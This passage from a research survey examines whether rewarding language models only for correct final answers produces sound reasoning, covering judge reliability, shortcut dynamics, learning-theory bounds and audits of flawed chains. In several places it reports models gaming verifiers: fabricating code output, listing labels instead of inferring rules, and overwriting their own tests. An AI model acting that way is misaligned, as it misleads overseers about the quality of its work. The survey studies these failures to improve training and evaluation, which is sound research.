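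Wen and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating the DAPO training and tracking the share of right answers that also had correct chains. This share rose from the first steps onward, both on problems the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on harder ones. However, answers improved faster than reasoning. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

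### How far to trust the judge

These chains would take a person too long to read, so a small language model trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged them. It checked each chain three times for errors of calculation, logic and concept, and for missing steps. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept a chain if it passed at least once, most of the time, or all three times. The lead on AIME held under all three rules.

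They checked the judge by hand on some of the hardest problems and found it fairly reliable, but they don't give an overall error rate. The judge sometimes contradicted itself from one reading to the next. In the geometry example, it spotted two wrong entries in a matrix but misstated where they were.

Having a judge check each chain several times helps less than the calculation used to justify it suggests. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of flawed chains would accept only 0.8% of them all three times. But a model that misses an error once will often miss it again, because it reads the same text with the same weaknesses. Even different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

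The effect of the judge's mistakes also depends on their direction. If just 0.1% of a model's attempts at a problem are flawed chains that the judge accepts, the model has a 64% chance of being credited with the problem at $k=1{,}024$. Such mistakes would tend to close the gap at large $k$, but it stayed open. Wrongly rejected solutions are a bigger concern. The judge counted missing steps as errors, so it may have rejected some valid but brief solutions by the base model, which would have widened the gap.

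Comparing one model before and after training also can't show how much of the improvement came from the answer check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH 500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards pass sound and unsound chains equally often, so under the theorem they should produce no gain. Researchers still disagree about why they did, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, so this doubt applies less to the clearest of Wen and colleagues' results.

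### Guessing slows the selection

Even when $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the difference may be small. After one round of filtering, the sound share of the kept attempts is

$$\frac{s\alpha}{s\alpha+(1-s)\beta}.$$

Take a model with 30% sound chains and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, and suppose that its unsound chains amount to guessing. If retraining reproduces the kept attempts exactly, the sound share depends on the kind of question as follows:

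| Kind of question | $\beta$ | Sound share kept, round 1 | Sound share kept, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0.02 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 66% | 98% |
| Yes/no | 0.5 | 44% | 71% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound chains by $\alpha/\beta$, which is 45 for the open questions and 1.8 for the yes/no questions. Blind guessing therefore slows the improvement but does not reverse it.

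GRPO's normalization makes this worse on the hardest questions. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, consider a question with four options that a model attempts 16 times. Blind guessing would produce four right answers on average. If only one attempt is right, the model has done worse than chance, yet GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage because right answers were rare in the group.

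Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, use the number of right attempts at a question to estimate the probability that the model does better than chance on it. With five options and 32 attempts, their formula gives about 0.6% if one attempt is right and 95% if ten are right. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 2,000 right answers, grouped by how often the model had solved the question. On all three datasets, training on questions of intermediate difficulty improved accuracy most. Right answers to questions that the model almost never solved helped much less, as one would expect if many of them were lucky. To correct for this, they give less weight to right answers on questions the model probably can't solve.

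*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes this problem in a medical reasoning model. Its GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions, and the paper reports that complex medical questions in this format often have simple, guessable answers. The model could therefore learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical reasoning.

Mathematics problems are much harder to guess. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 problems from the MATH training set by the form of their answers and classed 56% of them as "bounded", meaning that the answer comes from a limited set, though most of those sets are large. A random guess succeeds 4.8% of the time when the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, and 0.5% when it is a larger whole number up to 100 in absolute value. Their figures give an average success rate of about 1.5% across the whole collection, slightly below the 2% in the first row of the table.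 A model that knows which answers are common would do somewhat better.

### A shortcut that beats sound reasoning

Guessing is easy to filter out over time because most guesses fail. The theorem assigns a single pass rate, $\beta$, to guesses and every other kind of unsound chain. This can hide differences in pass rate among them, as an invented example with three types of attempt shows.

- *Sound* attempts work the problem out properly. They start as 30% of all attempts and pass 90% of the time, both on training problems and on new ones.
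- *Shortcut* attempts use a trick that suits the training problems. They start at 5% and pass 95% of the time in training, but only 30% of the time on new problems.
- *Guesses* start at 65% and pass 20% of the time on both.

The shortcut can score higher than sound reasoning in training because it takes fewer steps, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake. The 10% failure rate for sound attempts includes such mistakes. In each round, the loop multiplies each type's share by its pass rate on the training problems, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. This is the earlier conditioning formula, applied to types instead of single attempts.

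| Round | Sound | Shortcut | Guesses | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 10.6% | 29.1% | 70.2% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 14.4% | 8.3% | 84.9% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 17.1% | 0.4% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 70.2% |
| 34 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 59.3% |
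| 50 | 28.7% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 47.2% |

Everything improves for the first four rounds. Then the share of sound reasoning starts to fall, and at round 34 the shortcut becomes more common. Training accuracy keeps rising even as accuracy on new problems drops from 79% to 59%, so someone watching only the training reward would see nothing wrong.

The theorem's assumption holds at the start, when 25% of unsound attempts and 90% of sound ones pass. But the filter removes guesses much faster than shortcuts, so shortcuts make up a growing share of the unsound attempts. The pass rate for unsound attempts rises to 40% after one round, 68% after two, 87% after three and 93% after four. At that point $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, and every further round favours unsound attempts. In Rad and colleagues' terms, $J$ starts at 0.65 and becomes negative during training. They note that the two pass rates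 may drift as the model changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

Each step of Wen and colleagues' proof is therefore valid when its assumption holds, but that is not enough to show that $s$ keeps rising. They expect $\beta$ to fall as training removes spurious correlations, whereas in this example training raises it. They acknowledge that the assumption may sometimes fail, and that training could then reinforce a pre-training bias that happens to give right answers. For such cases they suggest adding methods such as learning from human feedback.

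In this model, the share of sound reasoning is guaranteed to rise every round under the stronger assumption that it has a higher pass rate than each other type, because it then always beats the average. If the shortcut's training pass rate were 85% instead of 95%, the sound share at round 34 would be 98% instead of 49%. The average pass rate of unsound chains at the start isn't enough to distinguish these two cases.

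### The case for expecting few such shortcuts

Defenders of answer checking can reply that the example assumes a very unusual shortcut, since few shortcuts get 95% of a large and varied set of problems right. Suppose the shortcut passes 95% of the time on problems that suit it and 30% of the time on the rest. It beats sound reasoning overall only if more than 92% of the training problems suit it, so adding enough problems that don't suit it removes its advantage.

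Varying the training problems works best if the model has to use one method on all of them. A model that can tell which problems suit the trick may use it only on those and reason properly on the others. Variety would then make the model use the trick less often but would not remove it.

Hard-to-guess answers help because crude methods rarely produce the exact answer to an open-ended problem. A shortcut also has less advantage over sound reasoning the more often sound reasoning passes the check, and if sound reasoning always passes, a shortcut can at best tie with it. Developers can therefore protect against shortcuts partly by accepting correct answers in unusual formats and giving the model enough space to finish.

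Pre-training may favour valid steps too, since models learn from much competent human reasoning. A rarer shortcut takes longer to overtake sound reasoning. If the shortcut in the example started at 0.1% instead of 5%, it would do so at round 106. That is only about three times as long for a shortcut 50 times as rare, but training may stop well before then, or the model may never sample the shortcut at all. In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO also reinforces rare types of response more slowly. When several types pass equally often, they predict that the one most common at the start will become dominant, whether that is sound reasoning or a shortcut.

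### What training does with errors it can exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much a low starting rate protects a model. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built errors into the checker. When the checker made random mistakes at moderate rates, learning was slower but final accuracy was about the same. When it accepted any response containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off below normal. With "python", it learned to write code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy in that run as 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker.

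The initial error rate did not predict either outcome, and collapse could occur even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. In another run, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly all the model's wrong answers, which left almost no signal for further learning. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become common.

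Models also find loopholes that nobody planted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from labelled examples. Some models instead list each train's label, which satisfies a checker that only compares labels. GPT-5 and Olmo3, both trained with RLVR, used this shortcut, while GPT-4o and other models without RLVR did not. Gupta and Joshi report that one model used it on up to 74% of hard tasks. In controlled training, checking only the labels produced the shortcut. A stricter check that also required the rule to work on a puzzle with the same logical structure eliminated it.

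Models do not learn to exploit every loophole. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that training with programming tests that accidentally accept some wrong programs did not make such programs more common in any of three model families, and they became slightly rarer in one. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' prediction for a positive $J$, because the tests still separated right from wrong programs on average. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which models could cheat by overwriting the code that tested them. Only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

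These studies give no general rate for shortcuts, and they mostly concern checkers that accept wrong responses. With an exact answer key, a shortcut has to produce the right answer each time, which is harder. Yu and colleagues report a case closer to the exact-key setting, on puzzles that involve manipulating a matrix. Their model's answers became more accurate while its reasoning chains shrank to vague plans that skipped the operations, and they attribute this to learned shortcuts.

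Gupta and Joshi identify the lack of a theory for exploitable errors, which a model can learn to trigger, as the largest gap in the field. Rad and colleagues' analysis covers only errors that are random given whether a response is good or bad. The experiments are also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

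## Why right answers do not certify the reasoning

Suppose a training run goes as well as anyone could hope. The answer key contains no mistakes, nothing fools the checker, and the finished model answers every training problem correctly. It still doesn't follow that the model reasons soundly:

1. The reward depends only on the final answers.
2. Two procedures that give the same answers on the training problems therefore earn the same reward.
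3. For any finite set of problems, some unsound procedure gives the same answers as a sound one.
4. The record of rewards therefore cannot show which of them the model learned.

Some training setups reward only the final answer. STaR's filter does this, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward almost does, though it also checked the format. Setups that reward individual steps are different. When the reward depends only on the final answer, two responses with the same answer must earn the same reward, whatever reasoning produced them. *AudioRSI* (2026), on models that reason about sound recordings, points out that a model that analyses a recording carefully earns no more than one that guesses correctly.

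One can always construct an unsound procedure that answers every training problem correctly. It stores the answers in a table, looks each one up, and writes arbitrary steps above it. Many less crude procedures also fit the training answers. If there are 1,000 yes/no problems in training and ten more outside it, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to answer the ten, all compatible with a perfect record on the thousand, but only one is right on all ten.

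The set has to be finite only if "unsound" means wrong on some other problem. A procedure can also answer every problem correctly and still write unsound chains, like the earlier program that adds perfectly but prints a line of nonsense before each total. Checking its totals would not reveal the nonsense, however many sums we tested.

None of this shows that a network would learn such a procedure, but the flawed chains and exploited checkers described earlier show that it sometimes happens. Yu and colleagues found that rising accuracy is a poor guide to what training does to the chains. On 19 of their 40 puzzle tasks, the model's answers came to depend less on the written steps, and on 17 the steps became less sufficient for an outside checker. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. These measures don't assess soundness, but they track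 properties of the chains that can't be inferred from the rewards.

### Where confidence in the reasoning comes from

Bayes' rule separates what the rewards contribute from what one believed about the training run beforehand:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{rewards})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{rewards})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{rewards}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{rewards}\mid\text{unsound})}.$$

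The last fraction can be very large. If sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and guessing 20%, ten right answers in a row favour sound reasoning over guessing by $(0.9/0.2)^{10}$, or about 3.4 million to one. But for an unsound procedure that gives the same answers as the sound one, the fraction is exactly 1, so more training problems of the same kind do not change the odds.

A model pre-trained on competent human reasoning may well be unlikely to settle on a strange procedure. If 99 of every 100 such runs produced a sound reasoner, a developer could be 99% confident in the next one. But to learn that rate, someone would have to inspect the reasoning of models from earlier runs by some means other than checking their answers. Training may well also produce a short rule rather than a long table of memorized answers, but a short rule can be unsound. For example, cancelling matching digits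 in a fraction is a shorter rule than finding a common factor.

Another reply is that varied training problems leave few shortcuts alive. A shortcut that fails on a fraction $f$ of problems has a chance of $(1-f)^n$ of getting $n$ independent problems right. At $f=1\%$ and $n=1{,}000$ that is 0.004%, while at $f=0.1\%$ it is 37%. If there are $K$ possible shortcuts that each fail at least that often, the chance that any of them survives is at most

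$$K(1-f)^n.$$

For a million possible shortcuts and $f=1\%$, about 1,700 problems bring this below 5%.

This is a strong argument against shortcuts that often fail, but the number of problems required depends on $K$. Counting every setting of 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate procedure would require more than a trillion problems. That count is far too pessimistic, since many settings behave alike and training reaches only some of them. But using a smaller count requires assumptions about which procedures training favours, which brings back the question of the starting odds. The argument also does not rule out procedures with $f=0$, such as the program that prints nonsense before its totals. Similarly, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), verifiers trained on answer labels need not learn about the steps if their input already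 reveals the outcome.

Defenders of answer checking can also argue that long computations are hard to get right by luck. If each answer is one of a thousand equally plausible numbers, the chance that ten blind guesses are all correct is 1 in $10^{30}$. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH 500, right answers and valid reasoning almost always occurred together in every model tested, and attributes this to the large number of possible solutions. When models instead had to pick the better of two responses, they often picked correctly but gave a flawed critique.

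That rules out luck, at least for open-ended mathematics, but a model can also reach right answers through memorization or through errors that regularly cancel. The MATH 500 finding does take the reasoning into account, because a language model compared each solution with a reference solution. Other studies are less reassuring. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of step-level feedback, calls false positives the main weakness of final-answer supervision, though it suggests that the MATH dataset may overemphasize the problem. Wen and colleagues also found flawed chains behind right answers, even after training. These studies used different models, problems and judges, so a low rate in one is weak evidence about another model.

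Each of these replies can justify a high probability that the reasoning is sound, given assumptions about what training favours. The probability may be high enough to act on, but it isn't a certificate, because anyone who doubts it has to examine those assumptions. A certificate can be checked without knowing where it came from. For example, anyone who doubts that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can multiply the two numbers.

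### What right answers do guarantee

Right answers on fresh problems support a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the model works. If the model's true error rate is $p$, it gets $n$ independent problems all right with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model makes no errors in 1,000 trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. If it makes five errors, the limit rises to about 1%. A model with a 0.3% error rate would still make about 3,000 mistakes in a million answers.

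The calculation requires fresh problems drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a correct answer key, and a model that doesn't change afterwards. It also requires that developers not use the test to choose the model. If they try 20 versions that each have a true error rate of 0.3%, and test each on its own 1,000 problems, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%.

The limit applies only to the distribution the test problems were drawn from. Suppose one type of problem makes up 0.1% of that distribution and the model always gets it wrong. There is a 37% chance that a test of 1,000 problems includes none of that type. Users who mostly ask about that type would then get mostly wrong answers, despite the model's perfect score. If every type of problem is at most ten times as common in use as in the test distribution, the error rate in use is at most ten times the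 limit, or 3%. The test gives no limit on the error rate for types of problem it could never contain.

A sound chain of reasoning always leads to a correct answer, so a wrong answer shows that the chain was unsound, as long as the model stated the conclusion its chain supports. A model that is right 97% of the time therefore writes sound chains at most about 97% of the time. Accuracy sets no lower limit on the share of sound chains, since a model could answer all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing a single one.

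### Auditing a sample of chains

To get evidence about the steps, someone has to look at them. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 chains at random from the model's attempts and a perfect judge finds them all sound. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of unsound chains, again for that model and that distribution of problems.

Real judges miss flaws. If the judge passes a fraction $m$ of unsound chains, an unsound share $u$ produces flagged chains at a rate of only $u(1-m)$, and the limit becomes

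$$u\le\frac{0.3\%}{1-m}.$$

A judge that misses half of all unsound chains raises the limit to 0.6%, and one that misses 90% raises it to 3%. If the judge never notices a certain type of flaw, the audit sets no limit on how common that flaw is.

False alarms matter as well. Let $q$ be the share of chains that the judge flags and $a$ the share of sound chains that it flags by mistake. Then

$$u=\frac{q-a}{1-m-a}.$$

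Suppose a judge flags 12% of chains and misses 30% of the unsound ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, about 11% of all the chains are unsound, but if it wrongly flags 10%, only about 3% are. An auditor can estimate both error rates by testing the judge on chains that experts have already assessed, but the estimates apply to the model's chains only if both sets contain the same kinds of flaws. Even a perfect audit of the text would not show whether the model used the steps it wrote.

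### The theorem that outcome supervision is no harder

*Process supervision* gives feedback on individual steps during training, while outcome supervision gives it only at the end. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step-level feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data cover enough of the possibilities. The theorem concerns how much data learning requires, not whether a correct answer shows that the steps behind it are sound.

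In their model, an attempt consists of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, and earns a true reward $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$. Process data include the reward for each step, while outcome data include only the sum, $R$. Jia and colleagues take a set $\mathcal R$ of possible reward functions and choose the one, $\hat r$, whose step rewards sum most closely to the recorded totals. They then use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and apply any algorithm designed for step-level data.

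A *policy* $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. If $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same average under the reconstructed rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}},$$

where $|D|$ is the number of recorded attempts. For a fixed accuracy, the number of attempts needed grows with $H^3$ and not exponentially.

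The coverage assumption is that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is not too large. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the policy that produced the data took it. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the data come from random choices, and $\pi$ always takes the first option. If the state is just the step number, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The same ratio for complete sequences of 20 choices is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The theorem is surprising because it only requires that $C_{\text{sa}}$, the smaller of the two ratios, not be too large.

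For a language model, however, the state is usually all the text so far. The last state then contains the whole chain, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ becomes the ratio for complete sequences. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimization, a method of training on preferences. In the example, this multiplies the attempts needed by about 500,000. The ratio is much smaller with a good base model. If the model already takes the desired option 95% of the time at each step, the ratio for the full sequence is only $1/0.95^{20}$, or about 2.8.

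Even with good coverage, the theorem concerns only total reward. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every possible first step and subtracting 0.2 from every second step leaves all the totals unchanged, so no amount of outcome data can rule out the change. The proof works because errors in $\hat r$ cannot cancel arbitrarily. The same continuations can follow every path to a state, so if the total error before a frequently visited state varied widely between paths, no continuation could cancel it for all of them, and some totals would be wrong. The error before each such state must therefore be nearly the same on every path, but it need not be zero.

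The theorem also assumes that $R$ is the sum of the step rewards one cares about. If those rewards measured validity, $R$ would have to count the valid steps, but an answer check gives a false positive full marks however many of its steps are invalid. An answer check fits the model if every step reward is zero except the last, which is 1 for a right answer. Process and outcome data are then identical, and the theorem implies only that labels for right answers can teach a model to give right answers.

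Jia and colleagues note that process supervision can correct a model that goes wrong midway and still reaches the right answer. They prove that a step's *advantage*, which is how much it changes the expected total reward under some policy, can replace the step's reward in training. If the reward comes from checking the final answer, an invalid step that makes the right answer more likely would have a positive advantage.

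### When outcome supervision is much harder

Without good coverage, learning from outcomes can be far harder than learning from step-level rewards, even when the only aim is a high total reward. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the favourable result to learners that gather their own data, using a related measure of coverage. It also constructs a class of two-step problems, described by $d$ parameters, in which a learner given step-level rewards can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. Any learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$ to come reliably within 0.1 of the best policy. The problems have only two steps, so long chains aren't the only source of difficulty.

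In a long chain, a right answer can be weak evidence that a particular step was sound. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats reasoning as a sequence of good and bad states, and notes that a chain can reach a right answer by staying valid throughout or by recovering from an error. Let $h_t(G)$ and $h_t(B)$ be the chances of reaching the right answer from a good and a bad state after step $t$. A right answer multiplies the odds that the state was good by $h_t(G)/h_t(B)$. Suppose the state was 80% likely to be good, and the chance of reaching the right answer is 90% from a good state and 10% from a bad one. A right answer then raises the 80% to 97%. If the model instead recovers from bad states 80% of the time, the 80% rises only to 82%.

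Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that this evidence fades exponentially with the number of later steps, because good and bad early states increasingly lead to the same later ones. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, $n$ attempts can reveal the quality of steps up to about

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end, where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the signal at the start. Emadi's example is a chip factory that tests 10,000 finished wafers, with $\Delta^2=0.2$. At $\eta=0.85$ the formula gives 47 stages, so a 50-stage process needs an inspection somewhere along the way, while at $\eta=0.90$ it gives 72 and the final test is enough. Doubling the number of wafers at $\eta=0.85$ would add only about four stages.

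Sampling more attempts from the same starting point, as GRPO does, also has limited benefit. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. Emadi adds that a score for the average step is the wrong target when every step has to be right. A 100-step process with 99% accuracy at each step gets 99 steps right on average but has only a 37% chance of getting all of them right. How far these results apply to a language model depends on $\eta$, which varies with the model, the sampling temperature and how one groups different wordings of the same step.

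In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims to have found the exact size of the gap between outcome and process supervision. For chains of $n$ steps, Guo claims, outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples, which is 6.7 times as many at 20 steps. The claim applies when different generators can produce the same answers through different intermediate steps, which is similar to the premise about matching procedures at the start of this section. Guo correctly argues that the claim is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, since $n/\ln n$ is within a polynomial factor, but the proof doesn't establish the gap.

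The main text gives an upper limit on the error with process supervision and a lower limit with outcome supervision, for $T$ training examples:

$$\text{error}_{\text{process}}\le\frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T},\qquad \text{error}_{\text{outcome}}\ge\frac{d\,n\ln T}{T},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the class of generators. With 20 steps and 10,000 examples, these limits differ by a factor of about 1.5. The longer proof in the appendix is worse for the claim. It arrives at sample counts proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\delta$ for process supervision and $1/\delta$ for outcome supervision, where $\delta$ is the target error. At a target of 1%, process supervision would then need 4.6 times *more* examples. The appendix nevertheless gives the ratio as $T/\ln T$ in favour of process supervision, which doesn't follow from those counts and isn't the formula in the main text.

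Even a valid proof would establish little about soundness, because Guo's learner only has to predict whether a chain reaches the right answer. The thesis also reports an experiment on MATH in which outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples to reduce the verifier's error to 15%. That result doesn't depend on the proof, but a single ratio can't confirm how the gap grows with chain length.

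## Flawed and unused reasoning behind right answers

Researchers who measure how often right answers come with bad reasoning look for two kinds of failure. A step can be wrong, as when a pupil cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. A step can also be valid but play no part in the answer, as when a model settles on an answer first and writes the derivation afterwards. A careful reader can find wrong steps from the text alone, but finding unused steps requires access to the model, because researchers have to change the chain and see whether the answer changes.

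### Olympiad solutions graded by people

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst figures for wrong steps. Seven evaluators graded five reasoning models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. A committee picks these problems partly because their solutions need unfamiliar ideas. Each evaluator was a former national-level olympiad medallist or had, or was studying for, a relevant doctorate. They counted a solution as correct if it dealt with every part of the problem and contained no significant error.

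Many of these problems ask only for a proof. On the ones with a definite final answer, the evaluators compared the answer with the solution behind it:

| Model | Right final answers | Fully correct solutions among those |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

These percentages probably come from small samples. The smallest counts that fit them are 48 right answers across all five models, three of which had fully correct solutions. With those counts, DeepSeek R1's 0% would mean none out of 12, and its true rate could be as high as 22%. Even so, most of the right answers lacked a correct solution.

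The grading standard also counts a chain as unsound if its steps are valid but don't suffice for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find every function satisfying $f(x^2-y^2)=xf(x)-yf(y)$. The model tries some simple forms, finds that $f(x)=kx$ works, and stops. The answer is right, but the chain is unsound because it doesn't show that no other function works. Mahdavi and colleagues found that this kind of trial and error, along with generalizing from a few examples, was more common on problems with a final answer. On proof problems, the models more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it.

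Invented facts were the most common fallacy in four of the five models, and Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers causes this. Their study can't test the conjecture because it doesn't compare any model before and after such training.

### Right for four kinds of wrong reason

On ordinary competition problems, the request is usually just for a number, so nobody expects a full proof. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to such problems by Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. For each problem, a model produced up to 256 attempts, and a reward model helped to choose one. The annotators could ignore minor slips that had no effect on the answer. They marked a solution as a false positive if it contained one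 of four kinds of error:

- *A jump in reasoning.* On a counting problem, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and then simplifying it. It carried out none of the calculations and then gave the correct answer, 245.
- *A logical error.* Asked for the largest possible value of an expression, a model assumed without explanation that a quadratic takes its extreme values at three convenient points.
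- *A calculation error.* A model put $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$ at about 3.32. The true value is about 3.85, but the problem needed only the whole-number part.
- *A conceptual error.* A definition called for a tower of exponents made of twenty-four 24s, and the model used only four. Both numbers end in 6, and the problem asked only for the last digit.

In the last two examples, the required answer leaves out the information that would have exposed the mistake. Asking for more of the result would make the answer check stronger without anyone having to read the reasoning.

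Accuracy generally rose with more attempts, whether judged by final answers alone or by people reading the solutions, but the gap between the two measures persisted. The false-positive rate was higher on harder benchmarks and depended more on the kind of model than on its size. On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

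Pass@N (pass@k with $N$ attempts) was affected most, because the model gets credit for a problem if even one attempt is lucky. The solutions to the extra problems a model seems to solve with more sampling are therefore the least trustworthy. This also matters for training, because GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare successes on hard problems, which are more likely to be flawed than successes on easy ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to write long chains, so their results don't show how common these errors are in current reasoning models.

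### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a model that had just been through the kind of training at issue here. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four attempts at each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of error types. Four PhD students then checked the solutions and sorted the false positives:

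| Type of false positive | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and claiming the rule for every $n$ |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Confused working, then the right value of $x$ from nowhere |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral |
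| Errors irrelevant to the answer | 15 | Finding $-5$ instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value |

These types of flaw differ a lot in seriousness. Many teachers would forgive a missing check that $x$ isn't zero. In a miracle step, the model writes invalid or disconnected working and then suddenly produces the correct result. The earlier working can't have led to that result, so it is unused as well as wrong.

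To find out where the right answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. Picking 64 numbers at random from the thousand possible AIME answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 for 83% of the problems where it had written miracle steps, against 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

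They think memorized answers from pre-training are a significant part of the explanation. The model can't easily solve these problems without writing out its reasoning, since even with a chain of thought it gets fewer than 20% of the harder competition problems right in one attempt. Many of the answers are also hard to guess. But they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and a model could instead use some problem-specific heuristic to narrow down the candidates. If the 83% comes from the 21 cases in the table, chance could also account for part of the difference.

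A direct route to the answer visibly raises pass@N, whatever its source. On AIME 2024, the model's score on answers alone kept rising with $N$, to about 58% at 1,024 attempts. When a correct answer counted only if Gemini also accepted its reasoning, the score flattened near $N=64$ and was only 26.7% at 1,024. So more than half of the problems counted as solved at 1,024 attempts had no chain that Gemini accepted. This is consistent with the CoT-Pass@K results, in which RLVR improved on the base model, because a model can write sound chains more often than before and still write many flawed ones.

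### What the rubric reward changed

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a reward for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for what a valid solution must establish, whichever method it uses. They trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against these rubrics and used its scores as the reward. The other training settings stayed the same.

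At 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024, the score counting only answers with accepted reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The score based on answers alone also rose, to about 84%, which was still 21 points higher. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more opportunities for mistakes.

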